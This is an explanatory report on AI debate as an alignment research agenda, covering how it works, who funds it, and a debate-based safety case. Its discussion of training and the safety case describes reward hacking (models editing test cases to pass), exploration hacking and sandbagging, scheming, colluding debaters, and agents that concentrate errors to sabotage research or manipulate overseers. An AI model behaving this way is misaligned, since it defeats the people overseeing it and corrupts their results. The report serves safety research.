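# Whether debate deserves priority as an alignment research agenda

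## How AI debate works and what giving it priority would mean

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Two AI systems argue against each other about a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Research on such supervision is called scalable oversight, or amplified oversight in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

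### Where human feedback runs out

Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues point out that for some tasks, such as labelling an image, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. There are also tasks where the person cannot recognise success, because the behaviour is too complex to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle.

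Raters who cannot check answers tend to reward those that look right, so training favours such answers even when they are wrong. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward by exploiting errors in how the reward works, without doing the task well. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes models that edit test cases to always pass when their software engineering training environments are slightly misconfigured. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models on an imperfect reward, and the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct work, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

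*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the problem formally. Suppose a function *f* gives, for every task, the response that people truly want, and that *f* is hard for people to compute but easy for a capable AI. The problem is how people can train a model to compute *f* and check that the trained model is doing so. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the general approach as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. AI systems help with the reduction, and the difficulty is using their help without having to trust them.

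### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game with five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to win more often.

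"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind. By design, most of the possible arguments about Alaska and Bali never come up. The debaters follow one line of dispute through a tree of arguments far too large for the judge to read. Each debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case.

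Both debaters in this game choose their own answers, so neither has to lie, but experimenters often assign one of them the wrong answer. If an honest debater beats every liar, a model that learns to play the game well should become honest.

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the authors treat as a question for experiment. If they are right, a liar loses to an opponent who exposes the lie. The authors then hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. To reach such an equilibrium, they propose self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs of the time did. They knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play would reach one.

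The only formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images rather than language. The judge was a small image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels, one for the right label and one for a wrong label. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false label in advance, and 74.4% if not. This is an early case of information asymmetry, in which the debaters can see a source that the judge cannot. The paper describes this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and it is not obvious that results for one carry over to the other.

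### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Adding up a long list of numbers shows how debate works. Suppose that 1,000 numbers add up to 500,000, but Alice claims the total is 500,100. Bob disputes this, so Alice must give one sum for the first 500 numbers and another for the remaining 500. The judge checks only that these two sums add up to 500,100. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice must then split that half in the same way. Each round roughly halves the set of disputed numbers, so after ten rounds Alice has committed to a false value for a single number. The judge looks up that number and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth from the start, the last number would have matched whichever halves Bob disputed.

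The judge has done ten small additions and one look-up instead of 999 additions. A million numbers would need about twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting the primes below an enormous limit, where the judge could never go through the whole list.

Much of this depends on the properties of sums. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong too. Bob knows the true subtotals, so he can always point to a false half, and the judge reads the last number without error. An argument about a medical treatment or a piece of software may lack any of these features. The authors doubted whether the method gives the right result when considerations combine in a more complicated way than addition.

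Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they need, gives the general version. The judge can be any polynomial-time procedure, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI supplies a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku, the judge can settle those in NP. When Bob argues against Alice, the problem becomes whether Alice has a statement *x* that the judge will accept whatever reply *y* Bob gives. In symbols this is ∃*x*∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀).

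If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play in a debate gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The proof that debate can solve PSPACE problems is short, because a standard theorem already equates them with chains of alternating moves, and a debate plays the chain out. Finding perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves is a PSPACE problem. An amateur cannot find the best moves but can count the score at the end.

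*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) calls this an analogy. Its theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is slow but never wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the first assumption with protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer expects the higher reward even with limited computing time. The assumption about the judge is a claim about people, so only experiments with people can test it.

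Even if debate worked, it would also leave some problems unsolved. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, warned that debate provides a training signal but does not guarantee good behaviour in situations unlike those in training. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed in a mathematical model that a debater can keep winning with acceptably accurate claims while choosing and framing them to serve some other aim.

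### Answering questions and training models

Debate can serve to answer a question or to train a model, and evidence about one use does not settle the other.

When people use debate to answer questions, the debaters argue over each hard question as it comes up, and the judge's verdict is the answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes this kind of oversight as a way to catch a model when it says something false. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described a cautious version in which the judge may decline to decide if neither side makes a compelling case.

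When debate is used to train a model, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. In the 2018 scheme, once training is done, users stop after step 2, where answers are stated, and skip the debate. The hope is that, having learned that lies lose debates, the model will answer honestly without an opponent. This use in training is a major reason for studying debate, but using debate to answer questions directly is easier to test. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, measured judges' accuracy on debates between models that had no debate training, as a proxy for how well debate would work in training. They noted that the theory gives guarantees only once the debaters have converged in training against the judge.

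Training needs far more verdicts than people have time to give. Developers therefore also use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model's verdicts supply the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares plain RLAIF with debate under the same weak judge. In the debate game, one player writes a solution and a critic attacks it. If the judge's votes give the writer a reward of *r*, the critic receives 1 − *r*. In either set-up, a player may win through the judge's biases or mistakes rather than by being right, which researchers call judge hacking.

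Reports of such experiments often use a measure called performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method closes:

(method − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

The share of the performance gap that a method recovers depends heavily on the baseline. Burns and colleagues, whose definition *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates, use the weak supervisor's own performance as the baseline and the performance of a strong model trained on correct labels as the ceiling. In the 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues instead used the best accuracy that RLAIF reached on held-out mathematics problems, 72.6%, as the baseline. Debate training peaked at 74.7%, and training on verified answers, the ceiling, peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, a gain of about two percentage points.

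### What experimenters compare debate with

Studies of debate as a way of answering questions use several comparison conditions.

| Condition | What the judge has to go on | What follows if debate does better |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question and the candidate answers, with no help | The debaters gave the judge something useful |
| Direct answer with source | The same, plus the full text that the debaters can see | Debate beats reading the evidence oneself |
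| Consultancy | One AI arguing for an assigned answer, usually wrong half the time | Opposition helps against one-sided persuasion |
| Open consultancy | One AI arguing for the answer it has chosen | Opposition helps against the AI's own errors |

Consultancy models the worst case of human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, concede that it is probably a weak baseline, because a judge who always believes the consultant gets only half the answers right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy, so the condition is not wholly artificial.

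The direct-answer baseline is more useful to a funder, because a judge who does as well alone doesn't need the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also test whether debate improves on the judge's own answer, by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

### Three meanings of priority

Whether debate deserves priority depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding. "Debate deserves priority" can express at least three different claims, and a person can consistently accept one and reject another.

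Debate might deserve to be the largest single programme, a claim that matters to a research director or a government choosing what to build a team around. UK AISI faced that choice in 2025, when its new alignment team took scalable oversight as its initial focus, with debate as the worked example. In UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the team said it aimed to "dramatically scale up" research on the method. To justify such a choice, debate must look better than each of its rivals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes one such comparison. It expresses more hope for debate than for weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and relying on it to generalise well. The reason given is belief in debate's theoretical properties.

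Debate might instead deserve a larger share of new money and researchers than it gets now. A grant-maker with uncommitted money or a researcher choosing a project faces this question. For them, the average merit of debate matters less than what one more person would add, which usually falls as a field fills up. Irving reasons this way about employers in an interview with Reed (2026), arguing that one more safety researcher would achieve more in a government or a nonprofit because AI companies already have many. The same reasoning could support or weaken the case for giving debate more, since the best method available might already have enough people, while a middling one might be so short of them that a small grant goes far.

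Or debate might deserve a place in the portfolio of a funder who spreads money over many approaches. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others launched in 2026, describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail", and lists debate alongside learning theory, game theory and several more. The grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is for that whole programme. To earn a place, debate needs a reasonable chance of working and should not fail for the same reasons as everything else in the portfolio. Useful by-products also count in its favour. One commenter on UK AISI's agenda did not expect debate to succeed but still thought that the subproblems it raised would be broadly useful.

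Sceptics make three predictions that bear on all these decisions. The first is that a dishonest debater will produce what *Debate update* calls an obfuscated argument, one so long that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find its fatal flaw with reasonable effort. The second is that debaters will learn to exploit judges' biases and blind spots because doing so wins debates. The third is that debate will improve so little on a judge's unaided answer, or on cheaper methods, that the same people and money would do more good elsewhere.

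## Who is investing in debate, and how much

No AI developer or funder publishes a budget for debate alone. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution in 2026. Both sums are closely connected with debate, but they pay for a wide range of research. If Resolution split its grant evenly among the lines of work it has listed, debate would get roughly $7 million to $11 million. Google DeepMind has kept publishing on debate, but how much it spends on this work is unknown.

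### Google DeepMind's programme

Google DeepMind, whose safety plan favours debate for its theoretical properties, has published at least one debate paper a year since 2023. Its researchers produced the doubly-efficient protocols of 2023, the 2024 tests of weak judges and the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind worked with Irving, by then at UK AISI, on prover-estimator debate. According to Irving, earlier protocols let a dishonest debater force an honest one to solve an intractable problem to win, and the new protocol rewards honesty at equilibrium. Because people at both organisations wrote that paper, a count of papers by institution would include it twice.

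Google DeepMind does not disclose how many of its people work on debate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, names 29 people who work on safety there, but the list is a poor guide to how many work on debate. It includes Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton, who have each led debate papers, and also Neel Nanda, who is known for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

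It is therefore hard to tell whether the effort grew or shrank in 2026. The papers moved from testing untrained debaters in 2024 to training models by debate in 2026, which usually takes more computing power. That suggests continued interest, but it isn't good evidence of a larger team.

### UK AISI's 2025 agenda

UK AISI was more open about its commitment. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, an earlier statement of its research interests, listed debate as one of several existing alignment methods the institute wanted to improve, along with formal treatments of interpretability and guarantees about a model's worst behaviour. By May 2025 debate had become central. The new alignment team published its agenda in its "Debate Sequence", though the team focused on scalable oversight more generally, as a way to train honest AI systems.

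UK AISI gave several reasons for starting with honesty. A deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. An honest one could tell them whether a proposed action would cause harm, and could help with the rest of alignment research without sabotaging it. The team also thought honesty was more tractable than other goals because it is fairly easy to define precisely and people can sometimes check it.

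The other distinctive choice was to aim for asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process with enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data, will produce a system with some stated property. They are a middle option between experiments on current models, which the team feared would be too weak as evidence about much stronger ones, and full mathematical verification of a neural network, which it feared might be out of reach. Debate suits this approach because it is a game, and theorists can try to prove that honesty is the best strategy.

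The team did not think such a proof was close. It wrote that existing theory predicts obfuscated arguments will keep debate from converging to approximate honesty. It chose debate anyway, partly because the gaps looked like problems that outsiders could solve. A month earlier, in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) had described the method, in which researchers write out the argument that a system is safe, find the steps that lack support, and turn each into a separate problem for people to work on in parallel.

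The agenda lists seven empirical and seven theoretical problems that arose from the team's debate research. Some are about debate itself, such as running debate protocols with people or current models to check that the game works. Others would matter under almost any training method. An example is detecting exploration hacking, where a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training cannot reinforce it. The team thought that existing problems alone, in debate and neighbouring agendas, could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as there were at the time.

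### The Alignment Project

To recruit such people, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. In the call for proposals, UK AISI acknowledged that many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate because its own teams and collaborators had worked most on those areas. It asked readers not to treat the level of detail as a ranking.

The fund announced its first awards in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen. By then, new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million (about $36 million). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000.

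Governments, companies and philanthropies all contribute to the £27 million, which includes OpenAI's £5.6 million. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would not change how the fund selects projects, but would let it support more of those that reviewers had already vetted. This is evidence that good proposals were short of money, but it reveals little about how OpenAI rates debate.

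The money may also be a one-off. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page stated that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to run other academic grants.

### The move to Resolution

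Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, left in 2026 to start a new organisation, Resolution. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would remain an adviser to AISI. Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, both from AISI's alignment team, also became founders, and Resolution expected more of their colleagues to follow. The other founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how neural networks learn) to alignment. Resolution launched as Sequent but changed its name within weeks because, Irving explained, a formal verification startup was already called Sequent.

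Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. It initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and Coefficient Giving granted it up to $160 million. Of that, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the base on to other groups. It intends to spend its computing budget on AI systems that help with research and on small and medium-sized experiments, and has ruled out large training runs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

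Coefficient Giving described this grant as its largest ever for AI safety in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). For comparison, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research. Redwood is known for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

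Resolution's founding announcement lists five research areas:

- scalable oversight, including amplification, debate and Scientist AI;
- learning theory, including singular learning theory;
- heuristic arguments, which try to explain what a model knows and to estimate how likely rare behaviour is;
- game theory;
- personas, meaning regular patterns in how a model behaves.

Amplification means helping a person supervise by having AI systems work on parts of the task. Scientist AI is a proposal by LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Resolution has since advertised for a philosophy team as well (*Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*), whose questions include what honesty means.

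Debate is a smaller part of this list than the founders' history might suggest, and Resolution argues that it depends on the other areas. A proof that the game has a safe equilibrium is useless if practical training never reaches it, and the organisation hopes that learning theory and game theory will show which equilibria training can reach. The $160 million grant supports the view that several incomplete approaches might cover one another's gaps, and is not a vote of confidence in debate.

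It is less clear what debate work remains at UK AISI. An April 2026 job advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, still mentions an alignment team and cites the debate safety case among earlier publications. But the advert was for a different team, which models risks from AI agents, and the hiring manager was Benjamin Hilton, whose AI Alignment Forum profile describes him as UK AISI's head of alignment. A month earlier, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertised posts on an alignment red team, which looks for misaligned behaviour in the most advanced models. When Reed asked Irving in June what the institute would do in the coming years, Irving named tests of dangerous capabilities, work on safeguards and advice on policy, but did not mention debate.

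Adverts and an interview suggest that UK AISI now puts more visible effort into finding misalignment than into developing a training method to prevent it, though they are thin evidence about the team's daily work. Several of the people behind the May 2025 agenda have left, so it is not a reliable guide to the institute's current staffing.

### How much of the money pays for debate

The most common error in estimating investment in debate is to count everything an organisation spends as spending on the method it is known for. The size of the error depends on how broadly one defines debate research.

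A crude estimate of debate's share of Resolution's grant is one-fifteenth, or three to five people out of 40 to 80. This assumes that the grant is split evenly among the five areas in the founding announcement, and that the portion for scalable oversight is split evenly among its three named approaches. The estimate could be much too low or much too high. Irving and Pfau have both spent years on debate, so it may get a larger share. But Resolution has said that it will begin with only some of the areas and that the final portfolio depends on which research directors join. Adding a philosophy team with a share equal to that of the other areas would reduce debate's share of the full grant to about $9 million.

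For the Alignment Project, four funded projects show the same problem. UK AISI chose three of them to illustrate the fund's range:

- LawZero is building its Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.

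The fourth, announced by the ELLIS Institute (2026), will support five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested.

None of the four is strictly a debate project. LawZero's counts as scalable oversight because one AI component checks another. All four qualify under the loosest definition, which includes anything that might help debate work. For instance, predictable training would help show whether debaters reach an honest equilibrium. It also matters whether a model can recognise tests, because such a model may behave well in training but differently in use.

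| What counts as debate research | Resolution, full grant | Resolution, base only | Alignment Project, out of four example projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate itself | about $11m | about $7m | 0 |
| All scalable oversight | $32m | about $22m | 1 |
| Anything that might help debate work | $160m | $108m | 4 |

The dollar figures assume an even split. Four projects are also far too few to estimate debate's share of the whole fund. Even if they were a random sample, debate could make up half of the 60 projects and still not appear among the four. Because the call emphasizes debate, at least a few of the other projects are likely to concern it directly. At the average grant size, every ten such projects would receive £4.5 million.

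Estimates of spending on alignment as a whole also depend on what they include. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The funder's own figure for that year is fourteen times as large because it also includes security, fieldbuilding and other technical work. Neither figure is wrong, but dividing one funder's narrow total by another's broad one would give a meaningless share.

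Grants that name debate tend to be much smaller than any of these totals. In October 2023, for example, the researcher Akbir Khan received $55,000 for computing power to run debate experiments, according to the grant record *Akbir Khan*.

The first row of the table is the relevant one for a funder considering one more debate researcher, because work on singular learning theory does not reduce the need for debate experiments. By that count, debate looks like a small field with a few well-resourced backers. The last row is relevant to a funder who worries that nobody is working on the problems debate depends on. Those problems have much more funding than they did in 2024.

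### Earlier programmes at OpenAI and New York University

Institutions have stopped working on debate before. The method began at OpenAI, which went on to study debates between people. By 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had found that debaters could win by using ambiguous language, and had added a form of cross-examination to stop them. They then ran into obfuscated arguments, a problem the new rules did not solve. OpenAI has given no public reason for moving on from debate, so it is unclear whether this problem was the cause. Irving went to Google DeepMind, then to UK AISI and now to Resolution, and each organisation took up debate research after he joined.

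A New York University group with links to Anthropic ran debates between people in 2023. Samuel Bowman, who gave a talk that year describing a cautious form of debate, was also working at Anthropic. Julian Michael, who led the experiments, listed debate as a particular interest on his university profile, for both training and evaluating models. There seems to be no public account of why the collaboration changed or whether its results played a part.

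The largest AI companies are still pursuing the broader aim of scalable oversight, which here means setting up training so that models help to supervise one another as they become stronger. In the interview with Reed, Irving described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a mixture of character training, "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring. Scalable oversight can be done without debate, so the companies' spending on it cannot be counted as spending on debate.

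## What a safety case built on debate needs to be true

In May 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI sketched a safety case for an AI system trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system will not cause a given harm. Earlier sketches had relied mainly on test results, while this one relied on a theory of what debate training rewards. They did not think the argument was strong given the techniques available at the time, but the sketch gives a funder a fairly complete list of what has to go right before anyone could rely on debate to keep a system safe.

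### The research agent and the four claims

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It is somewhat better at research than people, and it might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. Developers send a question to the agent in an offline datacentre, such as how a piece of AI software should cache its context. The agent has perhaps 12 hours to do what would take a person one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the agent advises developers in conversation but cannot run code. That copy would need its own safety case, because it could manipulate or blackmail the people it talks to.

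Developers train the agent through debate and go on training it in the same way while it works. The argument that this makes it safe has four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Once the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
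4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

All four have to hold. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the argument would have only a 41% chance of being sound.

### Whether training finds the best strategies

Good play here means play close to an equilibrium of the game. Developers can see when the reward stops rising, which shows that small changes no longer help, but training may have missed a much better strategy. The evidence offered against this possibility is weak. Computers can quickly find the equilibrium of simple games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate is not one of those games.

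The paper's main concern is exploration hacking. A debater might know a good counterargument but never use it in training, to keep people from learning of it. The reward would level off as usual, and developers would wrongly conclude that the debaters had reached equilibrium.

The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up much reward in this way. It lists several ideas for getting one but leaves the problem unsolved. Developers could freeze Alice, the debater who argues for an answer, and keep training her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that she had not been holding back. Developers could also take many samples from a model they trust and use the gap between the best and the typical sample as a rough minimum for how much more training should improve the model. According to the sketch, a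 robust guarantee will probably need new methods for looking inside the model.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can resist training in this way. They fine-tuned language models to underperform on certain tasks. Some of these models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore their performance, while still doing well on other tasks. Ordinary frontier models, without this fine-tuning, sometimes reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about their training.

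The same researchers could detect their altered models by monitoring outputs or by adding random noise to the models' weights, and supervised training on good examples quickly restored the hidden abilities. These results are only mildly reassuring for debate, because the altered models reasoned explicitly about underperforming, which made them easier to catch, and because developers most need debate on tasks where they have no reliable examples to train on. Experiments have covered simple cases of exploration hacking, but neither proof nor experiment yet provides a guarantee against it.

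### Whether winning means being right

Even if the debaters play well, the safety case still has to show that good play produces true answers. Nobody can check this directly, because debate is meant for questions whose answers people do not know. The safety case instead compares debate with an imaginary procedure, *M*, which lays out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. *M* would take far too much work to run, but if debate gives the same answers as *M*, and *M*'s answers are true, then debate's answers are true.

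Debate can fail to match *M* because of obfuscated arguments, which hide a flaw. *M* would expose the flaw by checking everything, but a debate that follows a single path might miss it, and training would then reward false answers. The best support for debate on this point is a proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) that, under the paper's protocol, an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average without much more computing power than she has.

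An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. Nobody knows how many real research questions have stable arguments. The proof also assumes that the two debaters can use the same heuristics, as two copies of one model could. Irving has said that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot answer.

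*M* itself might also be wrong. Researchers often judge a plan by a feel for what works that they may be unable to turn into a step-by-step argument. A false argument might also change the sense of a word from step to step, so that every step looks right to a judge who sees only that step. Cross-examination can catch this, but the protocol in the sketch does not include it.

The largest assumption about *M* is good human input, which the authors thought would be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. People must judge the final, small questions correctly often enough, and the AI model that stands in for them during training must reproduce their judgments. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the agent would learn to exploit systematic ones. The authors suggest measuring human judgment in fields such as mathematics, where the right answer is known, but acknowledge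 that the results might not carry over to other fields. Work such as *Confirmation bias* gives reason to expect systematic errors.

One reader of UK AISI's online version of the sketch asked why anyone would need debate if human input was already good. A co-author replied that people can often recognise a flaw they could not have found themselves, and that judging one small claim is easier than judging a whole debate. That is a fair answer, but it means people have to be reliable on whatever questions the debaters bring them, which may be very unlike the questions people usually face.

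### Judges' errors on questions the debaters choose

Irving discusses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Suppose human judges are right about 99% of ordinary research questions. Debaters who gain by confusing the judges will steer towards the other 1%, and after enough training the judges may see almost no other questions. We could then learn almost nothing about their accuracy in debates by testing them on ordinary questions.

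Irving partly addresses this by letting Bob overrule the judge on a small, fixed fraction of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up no matter which questions within that fraction the judge got wrong. This works in theory for debaters with unlimited computing power, but Irving was unsure how far it would hold for realistic ones. Someone must also decide which set of questions the fraction is measured over, and developers may be unable to describe the questions people normally face. They can record the questions that trained debaters raise, but they would still be assuming that people usually answer those correctly.

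Commenting on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose the fraction when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide an estimate. Otherwise, developers might raise the allowance until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this was not a great option, since it bases a safety margin on what keeps the system useful.

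### Low stakes and continued training

Good behaviour in training may not last once the agent is in use. The safety case addresses this with online training, in which developers submit every answer and action to debate and regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts. The agent then faces the same pressure to be honest during use as it did in training.

The agent can still do damage between updates, so the approach suits only low-stakes contexts, where a few bad decisions cannot cause much harm. Let *ρ* be the maximum loss from one decision, *k* the number of decisions between updates, and *T* the total number of decisions. If the training reward were perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system would grow no faster than *ρk*√*T*, so the average loss per decision would shrink over time. But the verdicts are wrong in up to a fraction *ε′* of cases, which adds a loss of up to *ρε′T*.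 This added loss per decision does not shrink, because retraining corrects only the errors that debate catches.

A mathematical argument supports this claim, but there is little sign that anyone has tried the arrangement. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. The argument fails if the agent interferes with its own retraining, or if a single decision could be disastrous. The hope is to extend the case to high-stakes settings, but the ideas for doing so are still early.

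### Why it matters who chooses the errors

A low error rate is reassuring when errors fall at random. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets 1% of them wrong, or ten on average, and that a false result gets past the developers only if the data, the analysis and the test of the analysis all go wrong. If each of these three steps has an independent 1% chance of error, all three go wrong in one run in a million. But an agent that can choose where to make its errors can get all three steps wrong without exceeding its 1% error rate.

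The safety case deals with this by assuming the worst case, in which every error is the work of a highly competent saboteur. Sabotage would take some number of bad actions, *Z*, and the agent is safe if it cannot commit that many in one run. In this example, *Z* is three and the agent makes about ten errors per run, so the safety case fails.

Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would bring the average down to one error in every ten runs, but those errors could be concentrated in a few runs. The agent could work perfectly in 29 runs out of 30 and commit three errors in the other. Resetting the datacentre would not prevent this, because the agent needs no memory of earlier runs to sabotage each run with a probability of one in thirty. To be sure that sabotage succeeds in fewer than one run in 1,000, developers would need an error rate below three in a million. The sketch does not estimate the error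 rate or *Z* for a real system.

As an extra check, developers would hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. But the paper may pass all five if the judge has a blind spot that covers its flaw, so repeating the check helps much less against a model that has learned where the blind spots are.

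Harm could also build up without any false answers. In his talk describing the safety case method, Pfau gave the example of a model whose every response is reasonable but which steadily steers researchers away from a promising direction. Holland and colleagues describe a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe while picking evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. In their model, what a debater conveys through such small biases adds up over many rounds. They proved that checking the average of recent rounds can catch a steady bias. A biased debater then wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased one still wins at least three times in five. The proof covers only that one strategy, and the check gives the judge more work.

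In the comments on the sketch, a co-author conceded that the low-stakes claim was its weakest part. The sketch had paid too little attention to the risk that the company would depart from the planned set-up, perhaps because the agent had talked someone out of it. Supporting this claim would require threat modelling, where experts work out how an attack might succeed, and tests in which people or models attempt the sabotage.

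### Scheming

Some critics object that debate does nothing about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training or testing so it can pursue other goals later. A scheming model can debate as well as an honest one can.

One reply is that a mostly trustworthy reward and an exploration guarantee would together be enough. A schemer that hides a flaw in its opponent's argument gives up the reward for pointing it out. If developers can show that the model is giving up very little reward, they can conclude that it is mostly playing to win, whatever its motives, without having to detect scheming or even define it. The same argument covers two debaters who collude against the judge, since either could gain by breaking the agreement.

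A commenter on the sketch argued that this moves most of the difficulty into the guarantee. In the worst case, developers would have to show that the model would reveal anything it knew that people could verify, even a secret password that training would never hit on by chance. The commenter thought this was nearly as hard as alignment itself. In practice, developers might also never know when they had trained enough, because more training would probably always make the debaters a little better.

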